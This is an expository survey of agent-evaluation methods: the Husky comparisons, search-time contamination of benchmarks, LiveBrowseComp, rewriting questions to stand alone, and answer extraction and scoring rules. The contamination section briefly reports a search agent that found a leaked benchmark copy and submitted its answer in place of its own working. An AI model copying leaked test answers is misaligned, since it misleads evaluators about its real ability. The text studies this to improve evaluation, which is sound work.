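Kim and colleagues compared Husky with DeepSeekMath, the model it uses as its mathematics tool. They gave DeepSeekMath whole problems with ordinary step-by-step prompting and no planner or code interpreter. DeepSeekMath scored 83.2% on GSM8K, while three versions of Husky scored between 77.9% and 79.9%. On MATH, DeepSeekMath scored 42.1% and Husky scored between 40.9% and 42.1%. Building an agent around DeepSeekMath therefore did not improve the score on MATH and lowered it by three to five points on GSM8K.

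The results were different on ten subtasks that Husky had not trained on. The first five in the table are from Google DeepMind Mathematics and the rest are from MathQA. Scores are accuracy in percent, and each Husky column is labeled with the model behind the planner.

| Subtask | DeepSeekMath alone | Husky, Llama 2 7B | Husky, Llama 2 13B | Husky, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 39.6 | 43.7 | 46.2 | 43.7 |
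| Basic mathematics | 44.3 | 62.0 | 68.3 | 58.0 |
| Calculus | 28.3 | 44.6 | 44.2 | 46.5 |
| Multiplication and division | 64.1 | 86.8 | 78.0 | 83.9 |
| Number theory | 44.4 | 53.9 | 52.4 | 47.2 |
| Gain | 55.5 | 56.8 | 57.3 | 58.6 |
| General | 53.3 | 51.7 | 55.6 | 53.8 |
| Geometry | 57.3 | 46.2 | 52.5 | 49.6 |
| Physics | 51.2 | 45.9 | 51.0 | 47.3 |
| Probability | 45.2 | 44.9 | 39.5 | 45.9 |

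The Llama 3 version of Husky beat DeepSeekMath on eight of the ten subtasks, though two of these leads were under one point. The 13-billion-parameter version beat it on seven and the 7-billion-parameter version on six.

Kim and colleagues suggest that DeepSeekMath was hard to beat on GSM8K and MATH because it had been trained heavily on their training sets in the same step-by-step format. They argue that breaking a problem into simpler steps helps on unfamiliar tasks.

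This is plausible, but the comparison does not prove it. Kim and colleagues assume that the ten subtasks were new to DeepSeekMath without checking its training data. Husky can also run Python, which DeepSeekMath could not do in this test. Husky's largest gains were in multiplication and division, basic mathematics and calculus, where exact computation would help whether or not the problems were familiar. DeepSeekMath beat every version of Husky on geometry and physics word problems, even though these were also assumed to be new to it. The loss on GSM8K could also come from a weaker planner splitting up problems badly.

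A better test would use newly written problems in the style of GSM8K and compare DeepSeekMath alone with Husky, both with and without code. If familiarity explained DeepSeekMath's lead on GSM8K, the lead should shrink on the new problems. Replacing the mathematics tool with a general model lowers Husky's scores, but that would happen whether the specialist model was better at mathematics or had only been trained on similar problems.

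If Kim and colleagues are right, any agent that calls DeepSeekMath is using a tool trained on GSM8K's training split. This is not contamination in the strict sense, because the training split does not include the test questions. But an agent's developers need to know what each of its tools was trained on before they can describe a dataset as held out.

### Searches that return the test

An agent with live search can find a benchmark's answers online during the test. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, tested three search agents from Perplexity in May and June 2025. They logged the sources each agent retrieved and flagged any question for which those sources included a copy of the benchmark on Hugging Face. They flagged about 3.4% of questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. The rates were 1.0% to 1.2% for SimpleQA,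 a set of short factual questions, and 1.9% to 4.2% for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In one case, an agent worked out an answer to an HLE question, found a different one in a leaked copy and submitted that instead.

On HLE, the agent Sonar Deep Research was about 20 points more accurate on flagged questions than on the others. The flagged questions may have been easier, so Han and colleagues reran them with Hugging Face blocked. Across the benchmarks, accuracy on the flagged questions fell by about 15%. If that means percentage points, the whole HLE score changes by about 0.034 × 15, or half a point. This is small, but leading models can have close scores. At the time, o3 was only 2.2 points ahead of o4-mini on HLE.

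Those figures cover only one website and one company's agents. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved Hugging Face pages in the same study. Han and colleagues also limited the Perplexity agents' searches to pages from before each benchmark's release. This lowered scores on HLE and SimpleQA, so later pages had helped, either by quoting the benchmark or by adding genuine information.

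Contamination is much more common with medical exam questions, which revision websites copy widely. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the open agent Tongyi DeepResearch retrieved both the question and its answer for nearly a quarter of the MedMCQA questions they tested. It got about 95% of those right, compared with 87% of the whole set. Finding a benchmark page did not help by itself. On MedQA, the agent scored 88.0% on questions for which a suspected benchmark page appeared in its search results and 92.8% on the rest. The lower score may be because agents search longer on hard questions and so are more likely to find such a page.

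A high rate of contamination doesn't necessarily inflate a score much. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. But it scored 97% without search, so search could add at most three points, and it scored 99% with search.

Wang and colleagues put the largest score inflation at 4%, on 149 HLE questions. This matches the gap between the agent's score on all 149 (24.8%) and on those for which no suspected benchmark page turned up (20.8%). However, they detected a leaked answer for only three questions, which could add at most two points to the score. Differences in difficulty between the two groups of questions may explain much of the rest.

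What should count as a leak is not always clear. Wang and colleagues count cases where an agent retrieves the article a question was written from, but in HotpotQA that article is the evidence the agent is supposed to find. The agent Valyu had no leaks on MedQA but a 78% leakage rate on PubMedQA, whose questions come from the medical articles Valyu searches. To test search, evaluators should block copies of the questions with their answers but leave the underlying documents available.

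Husky can copy a leaked answer only if the answer appears in the short search result that Google returns. Agents that open pages need more protection. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied forecasting questions and found that search-engine date filters are a weak safeguard. They recommend stronger safeguards or frozen, time-stamped copies of the web. Some developers now add their own protection, such as the "anti-cheating guard" that Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used on the web tools when they tested their search agents in *Bathys*.

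### Testing whether a question needs search

A closed-book baseline is the same model's score on the same questions without tools or supplied documents. If this score is high, the questions are a poor test of search.

Kim and colleagues report such a baseline for Tulu 2 7B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2. On StrategyQA, it scored 68.0% without tools but only 62.0% as the planner of a ReAct agent with tools. Husky scored 70.0%, only two points above Tulu 2 without tools, so a good StrategyQA score is little evidence that an agent searches well. Tools clearly helped on Bamboogle, where Tulu 2 scored 28.0% without them and 37.6% with them.

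Subtracting the closed-book score from the score with tools does not give the exact share of questions that the tools solved. Suppose an agent gets a share $b$ of the questions right both ways, $d$ only with tools, and $a$ only without them. The difference is

$$(b+d) - (b+a) = d - a.$$

This is smaller than $d$ whenever searching leads the agent away from some answers it would otherwise have got right.

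The baseline also cannot show how an agent reached its answer when it had tools. A model that can answer from memory may still search to confirm the answer, which is sensible and often what a user wants. A model that fails without tools may also rely heavily on memory when it has them, for example by recalling a few likely answers and needing only a quick search to choose between them.

### LiveBrowseComp

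*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examines how much search agents rely on such knowledge and introduces a benchmark of the same name that is meant to rule it out. The team first tested models on BrowseComp, whose 1,266 questions are supposed to need long web searches. MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% of them without tools and 73.0% with tools, counting a question as solved if any of four attempts was right. Its average accuracy per attempt without tools could therefore have been as low as 11%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 69.8% with tools but only 20.4% without. Search apparently contributed much more to DeepSeek's result, though the team had switched off its extended reasoning in the test without tools, which may have lowered that score.

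The researchers then had six models search a fixed document collection with all the supporting evidence removed. The models solved 6.2% of the questions on average, compared with 26.1% without any search. The researchers conclude that the agents mainly use search to confirm their own guesses, and do badly when they find no support. The prompts may explain part of the drop. The closed-book prompt told models to make their best guess, while the standard search prompt told them to avoid unsupported speculation. An agent that withholds answers it cannot support would lose points here, although users might prefer that behaviour.

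The team also traced where search queries came from. More than half contained key information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a retrieved document. People also search by testing guesses, so this isn't necessarily a fault. More worryingly, when the agents did retrieve supporting evidence, they used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

LiveBrowseComp has 335 questions that depend on facts published in the 90 days before it was built. The facts came from six regularly updated sources, including databases of films, sports matches and software vulnerabilities, and the team filtered out major news. Reviewers removed a question if older pages could replace all the recent evidence, or if any of three people solved it within 30 minutes. A separate group, who had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up, solved 31% of LiveBrowseComp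 questions and 30% of BrowseComp questions.

Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With tools, the eleven models averaged between 28.0% and 43.2% over four attempts, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. Individual models dropped by 13.8 to 35.8 points. The similar human results make it unlikely that the new questions are simply harder, so much of the drop probably occurs because models can rely less on memory.

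The ranking changed less than the scores. Seed 2.0, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were the top three on both benchmarks. DeepSeek v3.2 moved the most, from last on BrowseComp to sixth on LiveBrowseComp.

The benchmark's protection is temporary because the training data of newer models may include facts that were new in spring 2026. The questions are also on Hugging Face, where Perplexity's agents found copies of other benchmarks, so later tests will need new questions or an effective way to block agents from reaching the published ones.

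### When prior knowledge is an advantage

Removing the benefit of memory arguably makes a test less realistic. Someone who asks which currency is used where Billy Giles died will not mind whether the agent remembered the answer or looked it up. Remembered facts also make searching faster, because an agent that already suspects that Giles died in Belfast can check with a single query.

This is a good defence of the limited claim that an agent correctly answers questions like those in the test. A high BrowseComp score can support that claim even if the model already knew many of the answers, as long as its knowledge extends to similar questions outside the benchmark. The defence fails for memorised MATH-500 problems and for answers copied from Hugging Face, because users' questions rarely come with a published answer key.

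A higher BrowseComp score also doesn't show that one agent searches better than another, or that a new planner improved an agent's search. GLM 5.1 beat DeepSeek v3.2 by 68.0% to 51.4% on BrowseComp, which covers older facts, but trailed it by 33.9% to 37.6% on LiveBrowseComp, which covers recent ones. Han and colleagues argue that people use search agents mainly to find current information and to research reports. LiveBrowseComp is the more relevant test for finding current information.

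## Rewriting questions so that they stand without their passage

One DROP question is "How many total points were scored in the game?" It comes with a report of an American football game in which the Seattle Seahawks beat the Dallas Cowboys 13–12, so the answer is 25. Without the report, an agent can't tell which game the question is about, so it can't use a search engine to find the score.

If the test supplied the report, the agent could read the final score and add the two numbers without searching, so its result would measure only reading and arithmetic. Researchers call this the oracle-context setting, in which the passage containing the answer comes with the question. FinQA questions have this form, and Miola, Spaccavento and colleagues (2026) explain in *Enhancing Financial Question Answering* that they are unsuitable for testing retrieval because the same question can have different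 correct answers depending on which report comes with it.

Such questions are context-dependent, meaning they have no single correct answer without their source passage. Miola and colleagues avoided the problem in their benchmark by naming the indicator, the bank and the year in every question, such as Banco BPM's total assets in 2023. Researchers can fix an existing dataset through decontextualisation, rewriting each question so that it has one correct answer without its passage. Kim and colleagues did this with DROP and IIRC so that agents would have to find missing facts as well as calculate with them.

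### What a rewritten question has to preserve

*T²-RAGBench* (Strich, Isgorur and colleagues, 2025) calls a question context-independent if it has exactly one correct answer even without access to the documents. A good rewrite must also keep the original answer. If the rewriter named the wrong Seahawks game, the points question would still have a single correct answer, but it probably wouldn't be 25.

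Choi, Palomaki and colleagues (2021), in *Decontextualization*, studied sentences rather than questions, and their definition has a second condition that rules this out. The rewritten sentence must make sense with no surrounding text, and its literal meaning must match what the original meant in its context. For questions, the equivalent is

$$A(q', \varnothing) = A(q, c) = \{a\},$$

where $A(q, c)$ is the set of correct answers to the original question $q$ given its passage $c$, $q'$ is the rewritten question, $\varnothing$ stands for no passage, and $a$ is the gold answer.

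The table shows the kinds of edit that Choi and colleagues found in rewritten Wikipedia sentences.

| Edit | Example |
|---|---|
| Replace a pronoun or vague phrase | "The copper statue" becomes "The Statue of Liberty" |
| Complete a name | "Meg" becomes "Megan 'Meg' Griffin" |
| Remove a linking phrase | "For instance" disappears from the start of a sentence |
| Add a modifier to a noun phrase | "All fights" gains "in the Ultimate Fighting Championship" |
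| Add a phrase that applies to the whole sentence | A sentence about a film's prize gains "at the 2018 Cannes Film Festival" |
| Add background for the reader | "Charles Darwin" gains "an English naturalist and biologist" |

The question about points mainly needs a modifier that identifies which game "the game" is. Background for the reader is optional, and it can harm a test question by giving the agent extra clues.

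Some sentences can't be made to stand alone with small edits. In the training data of Choi and colleagues, annotators edited 60% of the sentences, left 31% unchanged and judged 9% infeasible. One infeasible sentence begins "The metals' ratios are even greater", which makes sense only after the comparison in the sentences before it. The sentences came from Wikipedia, and a pilot study had found news and literary texts considerably harder. DROP and IIRC passages also come from Wikipedia, which should make their questions easier to rewrite. However, Kim and colleagues' instructions to their rewriting model included no option to reject a question as infeasible.

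Annotators also produced different valid rewrites of the same sentence, so two teams that rewrote the same DROP questions would have somewhat different tests, and one might be easier.

### OTT-QA

Chen, Chang and colleagues had already rewritten a whole dataset for open search in *Open Question Answering over Tables and Text* (2020). They started from HybridQA, whose questions require both a Wikipedia table and the passages linked to it. Crowd workers had written those questions while looking at the table, so a question might mention "the players" when the table listed players from the Netherlands. As *LakeQA* (2026) explains, that phrase becomes ambiguous once a system has to find the table itself.

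Chen and colleagues first removed questions longer than 30 words and tables with too little descriptive information, which left about 46,000 of the original 72,000 questions. Crowd workers then inserted as few words as possible from the page title, section title and section text to give each question a unique answer. This often produced clumsy questions, so the team sent the worst quarter back to be made shorter and more natural.

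The team checked one rewritten question in each batch of six. They accepted the whole batch if that question kept its meaning and answer, still required both a table and a passage, and read fluently. About 71% of batches passed, and workers redid the rest until they passed. If 29% of questions had a fault and faults were spread at random, about 24% of the questions in the accepted batches would still have one, because five of every six went unchecked. The real share is probably lower, since each batch came from one worker and careless workers would have had whole batches rejected. Some of the faults would have been only clumsy wording.

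Even a sound rewrite can change what a question tests. In a sample of 100 finished questions, Chen and colleagues found that 9 could be answered from one text passage, 18 from two text passages and 4 from two tables, so up to 31% did not need the intended combination of table and text. These questions still have one correct answer, but letting systems search all of Wikipedia created new ways to find it. The same happens with the DROP points question, because an agent that knows which game it is about can find the final score on any results page.

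Chen and colleagues aimed for questions with only one answer in their collection of about 400,000 tables and 5 million passages. Husky searches the web through Google, where many more games, people and battles can match a description, so its questions need to be more specific.

### The rules for DROP and IIRC

Kim and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to rewrite the questions. Each prompt contained a passage, the original question, a list of rules and several worked examples. They used separate prompts for DROP's sports passages, DROP's history passages and IIRC, because questions in each group tend to be ambiguous in different ways.

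When rewriting a sports question, GPT-3.5 had to name both teams, since "the game" could otherwise mean any game. The same teams may have met many times, so GPT-3.5 also had to add one detail about a player's field goal or touchdown run. In the worked example for the points question, this detail is Steven Hauschka's 24-yard field goal for Seattle.

The prompt forbids details about passing, injuries or celebrations. Kim and colleagues don't give a reason, but scoring plays are easy to check because they appear in standard game summaries. The rule can exclude the best clue. In the Seahawks game, Ricardo Lockette suffered a broken neck that ended his career, and searching for that injury would probably find the game faster than searching for a short field goal.

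History questions often refer to "the city" or "the siege", so GPT-3.5 is instructed to use the specific name. In one example, "the siege" becomes the siege of Belgrade by the army of Mehmed II. If an event happened more than once, GPT-3.5 should add a detail to identify which one is meant, such as the century. When a question involves two events, it must not state both years, because a question about the time between them would then require only subtraction.

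IIRC questions already depend on information outside their passage, and the main danger in rewriting them is supplying information that the agent should have to find. To stand alone, "What is the population of the city where Lack was born?" needs the violinist's full name, Fredell Lack. Replacing "the city where Lack was born" with "Tulsa" would keep the answer the same but remove the step of finding her birthplace. The IIRC prompt for GPT-3.5 therefore requires the new question to need several reasoning steps, and to describe a person instead of naming them if the name would remove a step.

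All three prompts forbid adding information that directly answers the question. This matters most for DROP, whose passages contain everything needed to answer. An IIRC passage usually lacks the last fact needed, so GPT-3.5 could reveal that fact only from memory. The history and IIRC prompts also instruct GPT-3.5 to preserve what the question asks for, and to leave the question unchanged if it is already specific enough, which avoids adding unnecessary clues.

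### A rewritten question from start to finish

The sports rules work well on the question about Marcedes Lewis's touchdowns. The original question was how many yards longer his longest touchdown was than his shortest, which could refer to any game in which he scored twice or to his whole career. The rewritten version adds an ending that specifies the game between the Dallas Cowboys and the Jaguars in which David Buehler kicked a 34-yard field goal.

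GPT-4 solved this question with two searches and a subtraction, 42 − 9 = 33. Because of the added details, its first search found a summary of Jacksonville's 35–17 win, with Buehler's field goal at the top. The summary gave the date as 1 November 2010, one day after the actual date, but the second search still found the right game.

The question contains neither of the numbers needed for the subtraction. The ban on details about passes helped, because both of Lewis's touchdowns came from passes. If GPT-3.5 had identified the game by his 42-yard touchdown, it would have revealed one of the two numbers.

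### Where the rules fall short

One history example that Kim and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 is about a medieval conflict between France and Navarre. The question is how long after the conflict began the Navarrese tried to seize power. The passage dates these events to 1354 and 1363, so the answer is nine years. The rewrite adds "in 1354" to the first event, so an agent has to find one date instead of two. The question still appears to test whether an agent can find two facts and calculate with them.

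The history prompt has six examples about elapsed time, and in three of them the rewrite contains one of the two dates needed. The rules allow this, since they forbid only stating both years. A rewriter can sometimes identify an event without dating it. One example adds the year 1626 to a question about the Peasants' War in Upper Austria, but the passage also mentions that Martin Aichinger, who later became a rebel leader, lost his farm because of the war. Using that detail instead of the year would leave both dates for the agent to find, but it would make the search harder.

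A different problem with the question about Fredell Lack's birthplace is that its answer changes over time. The US census counted 391,906 people in Tulsa in 2010 and 413,066 in 2020, and IIRC predates the release of the 2020 figure. An agent that finds the newer figure answers the question correctly as worded, but its answer doesn't match the gold answer. Another IIRC question is about how many Super Bowls the Philadelphia Eagles have won, though it doesn't name the team. The answer was one when the dataset appeared and became two in February 2025.

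Choi and colleagues deliberately left time out of their definition. They kept the words "thus far" in a sentence about Croatia's best World Cup result because they assumed that the new reader would read it at the same time as the original one. That assumption fails for a benchmark that researchers use for years. Adding "in the 2010 census" to the population question would keep its answer from changing, but none of the three GPT-3.5 prompts includes an instruction to add a reference date for facts that change.

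A question with too little detail can match several events. In one sports example, the added detail is that Robbie Gould kicked a 36-yard field goal in the first quarter of a game between Detroit and Chicago. These teams play each other twice a season, and Gould kicked for Chicago from 2005 to 2015, so the question could be about any of roughly 20 other games. If each of them has an independent probability $p$ of including the same detail, the probability that none does is

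$$(1-p)^{20}.$$

This is about 82% for $p = 0.01$ and 67% for $p = 0.02$. For two teams that had met only two other times, it would be at least 96% for both values of $p$, so one detail is much safer for teams that rarely meet.

Adding details to a question makes its match more specific, but each detail could be wrong. *DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) describes this tension in fact-checking, where systems split a text into small claims and rewrite each one to stand alone. In its example, "He was a director" becomes a claim that Quentin Tarantino was an influential director in the 1930s. The original claim is true of Tarantino, but the added date makes the rewritten one false. Similarly, a football question that gives the wrong length for a field goal matches no game.

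An accurate detail can also mislead. One rewritten question asks who scored the first touchdown in a game between Oakland and Houston, and identifies the game by Vonta Leach's one-yard touchdown run in the first quarter. Leach is therefore a plausible wrong answer. The correct answer is Chaz Schilens, who had scored earlier in that quarter. GPT-3.5's own rewrite of the question avoids this problem by identifying the game by two Sebastian Janikowski field goals.

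### When clearer questions become easier

Rewriting can change a question's difficulty even if it doesn't reveal the answer. In *Query Disambiguation via Answer-Free Context*, Majurski and Matuszek (2026) had language models rewrite questions from many benchmarks using background text from which another model had removed the answer. One question asks what kind of lasers use zinc sulfide crystals. The rewrite asks which part of the electromagnetic spectrum such lasers work in. This clarifies what "kind" means and narrows the possible answers.

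On average, the tested models scored about 13 percentage points higher on the rewritten questions. On a set of chemistry and biology questions from Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5 mini improved from 13.9% to 37.2%. Adding the same background text to the original questions did not consistently improve scores.

The rewriting model also saw the correct answer, so some of the gain could come from hints in the rewritten questions. Majurski and Matuszek tried to prevent this by having a language model rate how strongly each question hinted at its answer. They discarded any rewrite that was rated higher than the original or differed too much from it in meaning. These filters depend on the judgement of one model, which may miss subtle hints. Whatever caused the gain, scores on rewritten questions are not comparable with scores on the originals.

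### What Kim and colleagues checked

Kim and colleagues report which model rewrote the 200 DROP and 200 IIRC test questions, its settings, the full prompts and a few finished examples. They don't say whether anyone checked the rewritten questions, how many had several possible answers, or how many gold answers had gone out of date. They describe human checking only for HuskyQA, where annotators rejected more than a third of the test questions. GPT-4 had written those questions from scratch, so the share of faulty questions in the rewritten sets may be quite different.

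Kim and colleagues kept only training trajectories that reached the gold answer, which removed some of the faulty rewrites. If a rewrite pointed to the wrong game, GPT-4 would usually give the wrong answer, and they would drop the example. They did not filter the test questions this way.

No system in the paper scored above 28.0% on the rewritten DROP questions or 34.5% on the IIRC ones, and faulty questions may be part of the reason. If agents cannot reach the gold answer for a share $f$ of the questions, an agent that scores $s$ overall scores $s/(1-f)$ on the rest. If a quarter of the DROP questions were faulty, Husky's 26.0% would mean about 35% on the others. Faulty questions affect comparisons between agents less, since all the agents answered the same questions, but they make the scores a poor guide to how often an agent would answer a clear question correctly.

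A simple check would be to give a strong model both the passage and the rewritten question. If the model no longer reaches the gold answer, the rewrite has probably changed the question's meaning. A correct answer doesn't prove that the question is specific enough, because the passage still shows which event it is about. Someone would also have to judge the question without the passage.

### The validation of T²-RAGBench

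Strich and colleagues did both kinds of check on a much larger set of questions from FinQA and the similar datasets ConvFinQA (conversations about financial reports) and TAT-DQA (a relative of TAT-QA). They kept only questions with numerical answers, and only the first question from each conversation, which left 23,088 questions on 7,318 documents.

The open model Llama 3.3 70B rewrote every question using the document and information about it, such as the company's name and the year of the report. The average question grew from 19 to 34 tokens (words or parts of words), while the gold answers stayed the same. For example, "What was the total intrinsic value of RSUs which vested during 2019?", whose answer is $229.3 million, became a question about Microchip Technology in the year ended 31 March 2019. RSUs are company shares that employees receive over time. The company name identifies the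 report, and the date shows that "2019" means a financial year.

Four financial experts then labelled samples of original and rewritten questions. They judged only 11.8% of the originals to be context-independent. For the rewritten questions, the abstract gives 91.3% and the main text gives 93%, with no explanation for the difference. Perhaps only one figure is weighted by the sizes of the three datasets. The sample included about 300 rewritten questions, so the margin of error is around three percentage points and the two figures are compatible. At these rates, roughly 1,600 to 2,000 of the 23,088 rewritten questions would still have more than one possible answer.

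The experts' labels agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.87. This measure corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of matching labels and $p_e$ is the share expected if the annotators labelled independently at their usual rates. About half of all the questions were context-independent, so $p_e$ is close to 0.5, and a kappa of 0.87 corresponds to matching labels on about 93% of questions.

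High agreement was easier to reach because the sample mixed vague originals with rewrites that named a company and a year. The experts could also see the source document and both versions of each question. They judged whether a question looked unambiguous, so a question that passed could still have a second answer in the other 7,317 documents.

To test whether the rewritten questions kept their original meaning, Strich and colleagues gave Llama the correct document with either the original or the rewritten question. Accuracy differed by at most 2% on any of the three datasets and by less than 0.05% on average. This is good evidence that rewriting rarely changed a question's meaning, although some questions could have become harder and others easier, with the effects cancelling out in the average.

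They also examined 1,583 wrong answers from the test in which the model was given the correct document, and traced about 6% of them to rewriting. In nearly 90% of those cases, the rewrite turned a question about an amount into one about a percentage. Llama got about 27% of all questions wrong in this setting, so rewriting errors affected roughly 0.27 × 0.06, or 1.6%, of the benchmark. Vague rewrites would not show up in this figure, because the model already had the right document.

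Some of the sample rewrites in the paper have faults of this less visible kind. One original question is "what is the growth rate in net revenue from 2010 to 2011?" and comes from the report of Entergy Louisiana, a subsidiary of Entergy. The rewrite mentions only "Entergy", so an agent could reasonably look up the parent company and get a different answer. The original is unambiguous when supplied with the subsidiary's page, which shows that net revenue fell from $1,043.7 million to $886.2 million, or by about 15%.

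In another sample, a question about the change in Adobe's data centre cost growth became one about the "decrease", which reveals the direction of the change. In a third, the question was about Union Pacific's free cash flow in 2009, and the rewrite added the company's formula. Companies define free cash flow differently, so the formula removes an ambiguity, but it also shows an agent which figures to combine.

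These results don't apply directly to Husky's questions. Llama had the company and year for each document, which are enough to identify most financial reports. GPT-3.5 had to choose an identifying detail from a long account of a game or a war, so mistakes were more likely.

### What the retrieval results measure

Strich and colleagues used the rewritten questions to compare ways of finding the right document. Each search method passed its top three results to Llama, which answered the question. The table shows the percentage of questions for which the three results included the correct document, and the percentage Llama answered correctly, allowing for small rounding differences.

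| What the model received | Correct document found | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No document | – | 5.1 |
| Documents closest in meaning to the question | 39.8 | 35.8 |
| Documents chosen by meaning and keywords | 49.4 | 40.9 |
| Documents closest in meaning, reordered by a second model | 33.0 | 30.5 |
| Documents closest to an invented sample document | 37.1 | 33.6 |
| Summaries, chosen by searching the summaries | 46.4 | 22.2 |
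| Full documents, chosen by searching the summaries | 46.3 | 39.5 |
| The correct document, supplied directly | 100 | 72.7 |

In the closed-book baseline, the model scored 5.1% without documents, so it could rarely answer from memory and the rewritten questions rarely gave the answer away. Supplying the correct document raised the score by about 68 points, which measures how much the questions depend on their documents.

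Search does not account for the remaining 27 points, from 72.7% to 100%. In the errors that Strich and colleagues examined, the model most often miscalculated, took the wrong value from a table or did unnecessary calculations. The faulty rewrites also contribute to this gap, as do faulty original questions, which accounted for about 5% of the errors.

The best search method, which combined meaning and keywords, was about 32 points below the score with the correct document supplied. Missing documents explain most of this gap. If the model answered 72.7% of questions correctly when the search found the correct document and 5.1% when it didn't, its overall score would be

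$$0.494 \times 72.7 + 0.506 \times 5.1 \approx 38.5\%.$$

The actual score was 40.9%. The extra two points may come from questions that can also be answered from another document. Strich and colleagues assume that only one document contains the information needed for each question, but Miola and colleagues note that financial reports commonly repeat figures from earlier years. A search that returns the following year's report would count as a failure even if it led to the right answer. The search may also have done better on questions that were easy to answer.

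The two methods that searched summaries found the correct document equally often, but the model scored 17 points lower when it received the summaries instead of the full documents. The summaries left out numbers that it needed. Husky could lose needed numbers in a similar way, because it condenses every search result into a sentence before the planner receives it.

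## Extracting the final answer and marking text answers

When Husky's planner finds the answer to the Texas question in its history, it writes "The answer is 1,972." and stops. Before a program can compare this with the gold answer, it has to isolate 1,972 from the rest of the text, a step called answer extraction. Extraction is easy here, but many agents write several paragraphs of reasoning that also mention wrong candidates. A marking rule then determines whether the extracted answer agrees with the gold answer. Changing either step can move a score by several points, even if the agent's responses stay the same.

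### Ways to extract an answer

| Method | What the program takes as the answer | A typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase | The text after words such as "The answer is" | The agent uses the phrase earlier for a guess |
| Answer tags | The text between an opening and a closing tag | The agent forgets a tag |
| "Finish" action | The text submitted with an action that ends the run | The agent never takes this action |
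| Last number | The final number in the response | The response ends with some other number |
| Second model | Whatever another language model identifies as the answer | The second model picks the wrong candidate or corrects a mistake |

Husky marks its final answer with a fixed phrase, although GPT-4 used a tag in the trajectories that Husky learned from. ReAct agents usually end with a "finish" action. Another method, popular for mathematics because the agent doesn't have to mark its answer, is for a program to take the last number in the output, but this can pick the wrong number. If an agent wrote that Texas is 1,972 square inches larger on a map where one inch represents 100 square miles, the program would extract 100 instead of 1,972.

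Hou, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning*, compared the last-number rule with a language model that judged whether each response was correct. They had people mark 400 responses, 100 from each of four open models.

| Measure, in percent | Last-number rule | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted responses that were correct (precision) | 99.6 | 98.9 |
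| Correct responses that were accepted (recall) | 93.4 | 95.6 |
| Wrong responses that were accepted | 0.8 | 2.4 |

These rates fit a sample of about 273 correct and 127 wrong responses. In that case, the rule rejected 18 correct responses and accepted one wrong one, while the language model rejected 12 and accepted three. The four models' combined accuracy would be 64% by the rule, 66% by the language model and 68% by human marking, so both methods were slightly too strict. Because the language model both extracted and marked the answers, the comparison doesn't show how much of the roughly two-point difference between the methods came from extraction.

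### Missing answers and broken formats

If Husky's planner has not stated an answer by its limit of ten steps, there is nothing to extract and the question counts as wrong, even if the answer is already in the history. Other developers ask for a guess at this point. Hasson, Chakravarty and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable RAG*, describe a search agent that normally runs until it submits an answer. When it reaches its step limit, the harness sends the model everything gathered so far and tells it to give its best answer. Some of these guesses will be right, so this rule can only help the agent's score. (How many steps each agent should get is a separate question of fairness.)

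An agent can also finish in time but break the required format. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, trained models to put their reasoning, answer and confidence in separate tags. If the program found no valid answer, it added the words "Thinking time ended. My final answer is" and had the model continue. During training, the models earned an extra point for each correctly formatted response, and they soon followed the format almost perfectly and rarely needed this fallback.

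Without a fallback, this kind of training can look like an improvement in knowledge. Suppose a model reaches the correct answer on 40% of questions but follows the format only 80% of the time. If the two are independent, it scores 32%. Training that raises format compliance to 99% would lift the score to 39.6%, although the model still reaches the correct answer on only 40% of questions.

Kim and colleagues compare both prompted and trained agents. ReAct learned how to present its answers from a few examples in its prompt, while Husky, Lumos and FireAct were trained on trajectories. Husky's training trajectories had also been filtered, which left mostly answers worded in a way that the marking rule accepts. A trained agent is therefore more reliable at producing an answer that can be extracted, and the wording of that answer is more likely to match.

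### Exact match

Exact match (EM) gives a response a score of 1 if it equals a gold answer after normalisation, and 0 otherwise. The usual program, which HotpotQA's creators adapted from the reading dataset SQuAD, normalises both strings in four steps:

1. Change all letters to lower case.
2. Delete punctuation.
3. Delete the articles "a", "an" and "the".
4. Reduce repeated spaces to one.

If $n$ is this procedure, $a$ the extracted answer and $G$ the set of gold answers, then

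$$\mathrm{EM}(a, G) = \max_{g \in G} \mathbf{1}[n(a) = n(g)].$$

Normalisation ignores capitalisation and removes articles, so "The Beatles" matches "beatles". But "President Barack Obama" scores 0 against "Barack Obama", because normalisation doesn't remove titles. The same happens with nicknames, middle names, and dates written in a different order, unless the dataset's creators listed them as alternative gold answers.

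Exact match rarely accepts a wrong answer, so most of its errors are correct answers marked wrong. It rejects few correct answers from an agent that replies in two or three words, but it can reject nearly all of them from an agent that tends to reply in full sentences.

### Token F1

Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. After the same normalisation, let $c$ be the number of words that the response and the gold answer have in common, counting repeated words as often as they occur in both. Precision $P$ is $c$ divided by the number of words in the response, and recall $R$ is $c$ divided by the number in the gold answer. The score is

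$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

If the response is "President Barack Obama" and the gold answer is "Barack Obama", two of the three words in the response match, so $P = 2/3$. Both words of the gold answer appear in the response, so $R = 1$ and the score is 0.8. This is more reasonable than 0, but still too low for a fully correct answer.

Token F1 can also give a high score to a wrong answer. If the gold answer is "George W. Bush" and the agent names his father, "George H. W. Bush", then $P = 3/4$, $R = 1$ and the score is about 0.86. If the agent writes "George H.W. Bush" instead, without the space between the initials, deleting the punctuation leaves "hw" as a single word and the score drops to 0.67.

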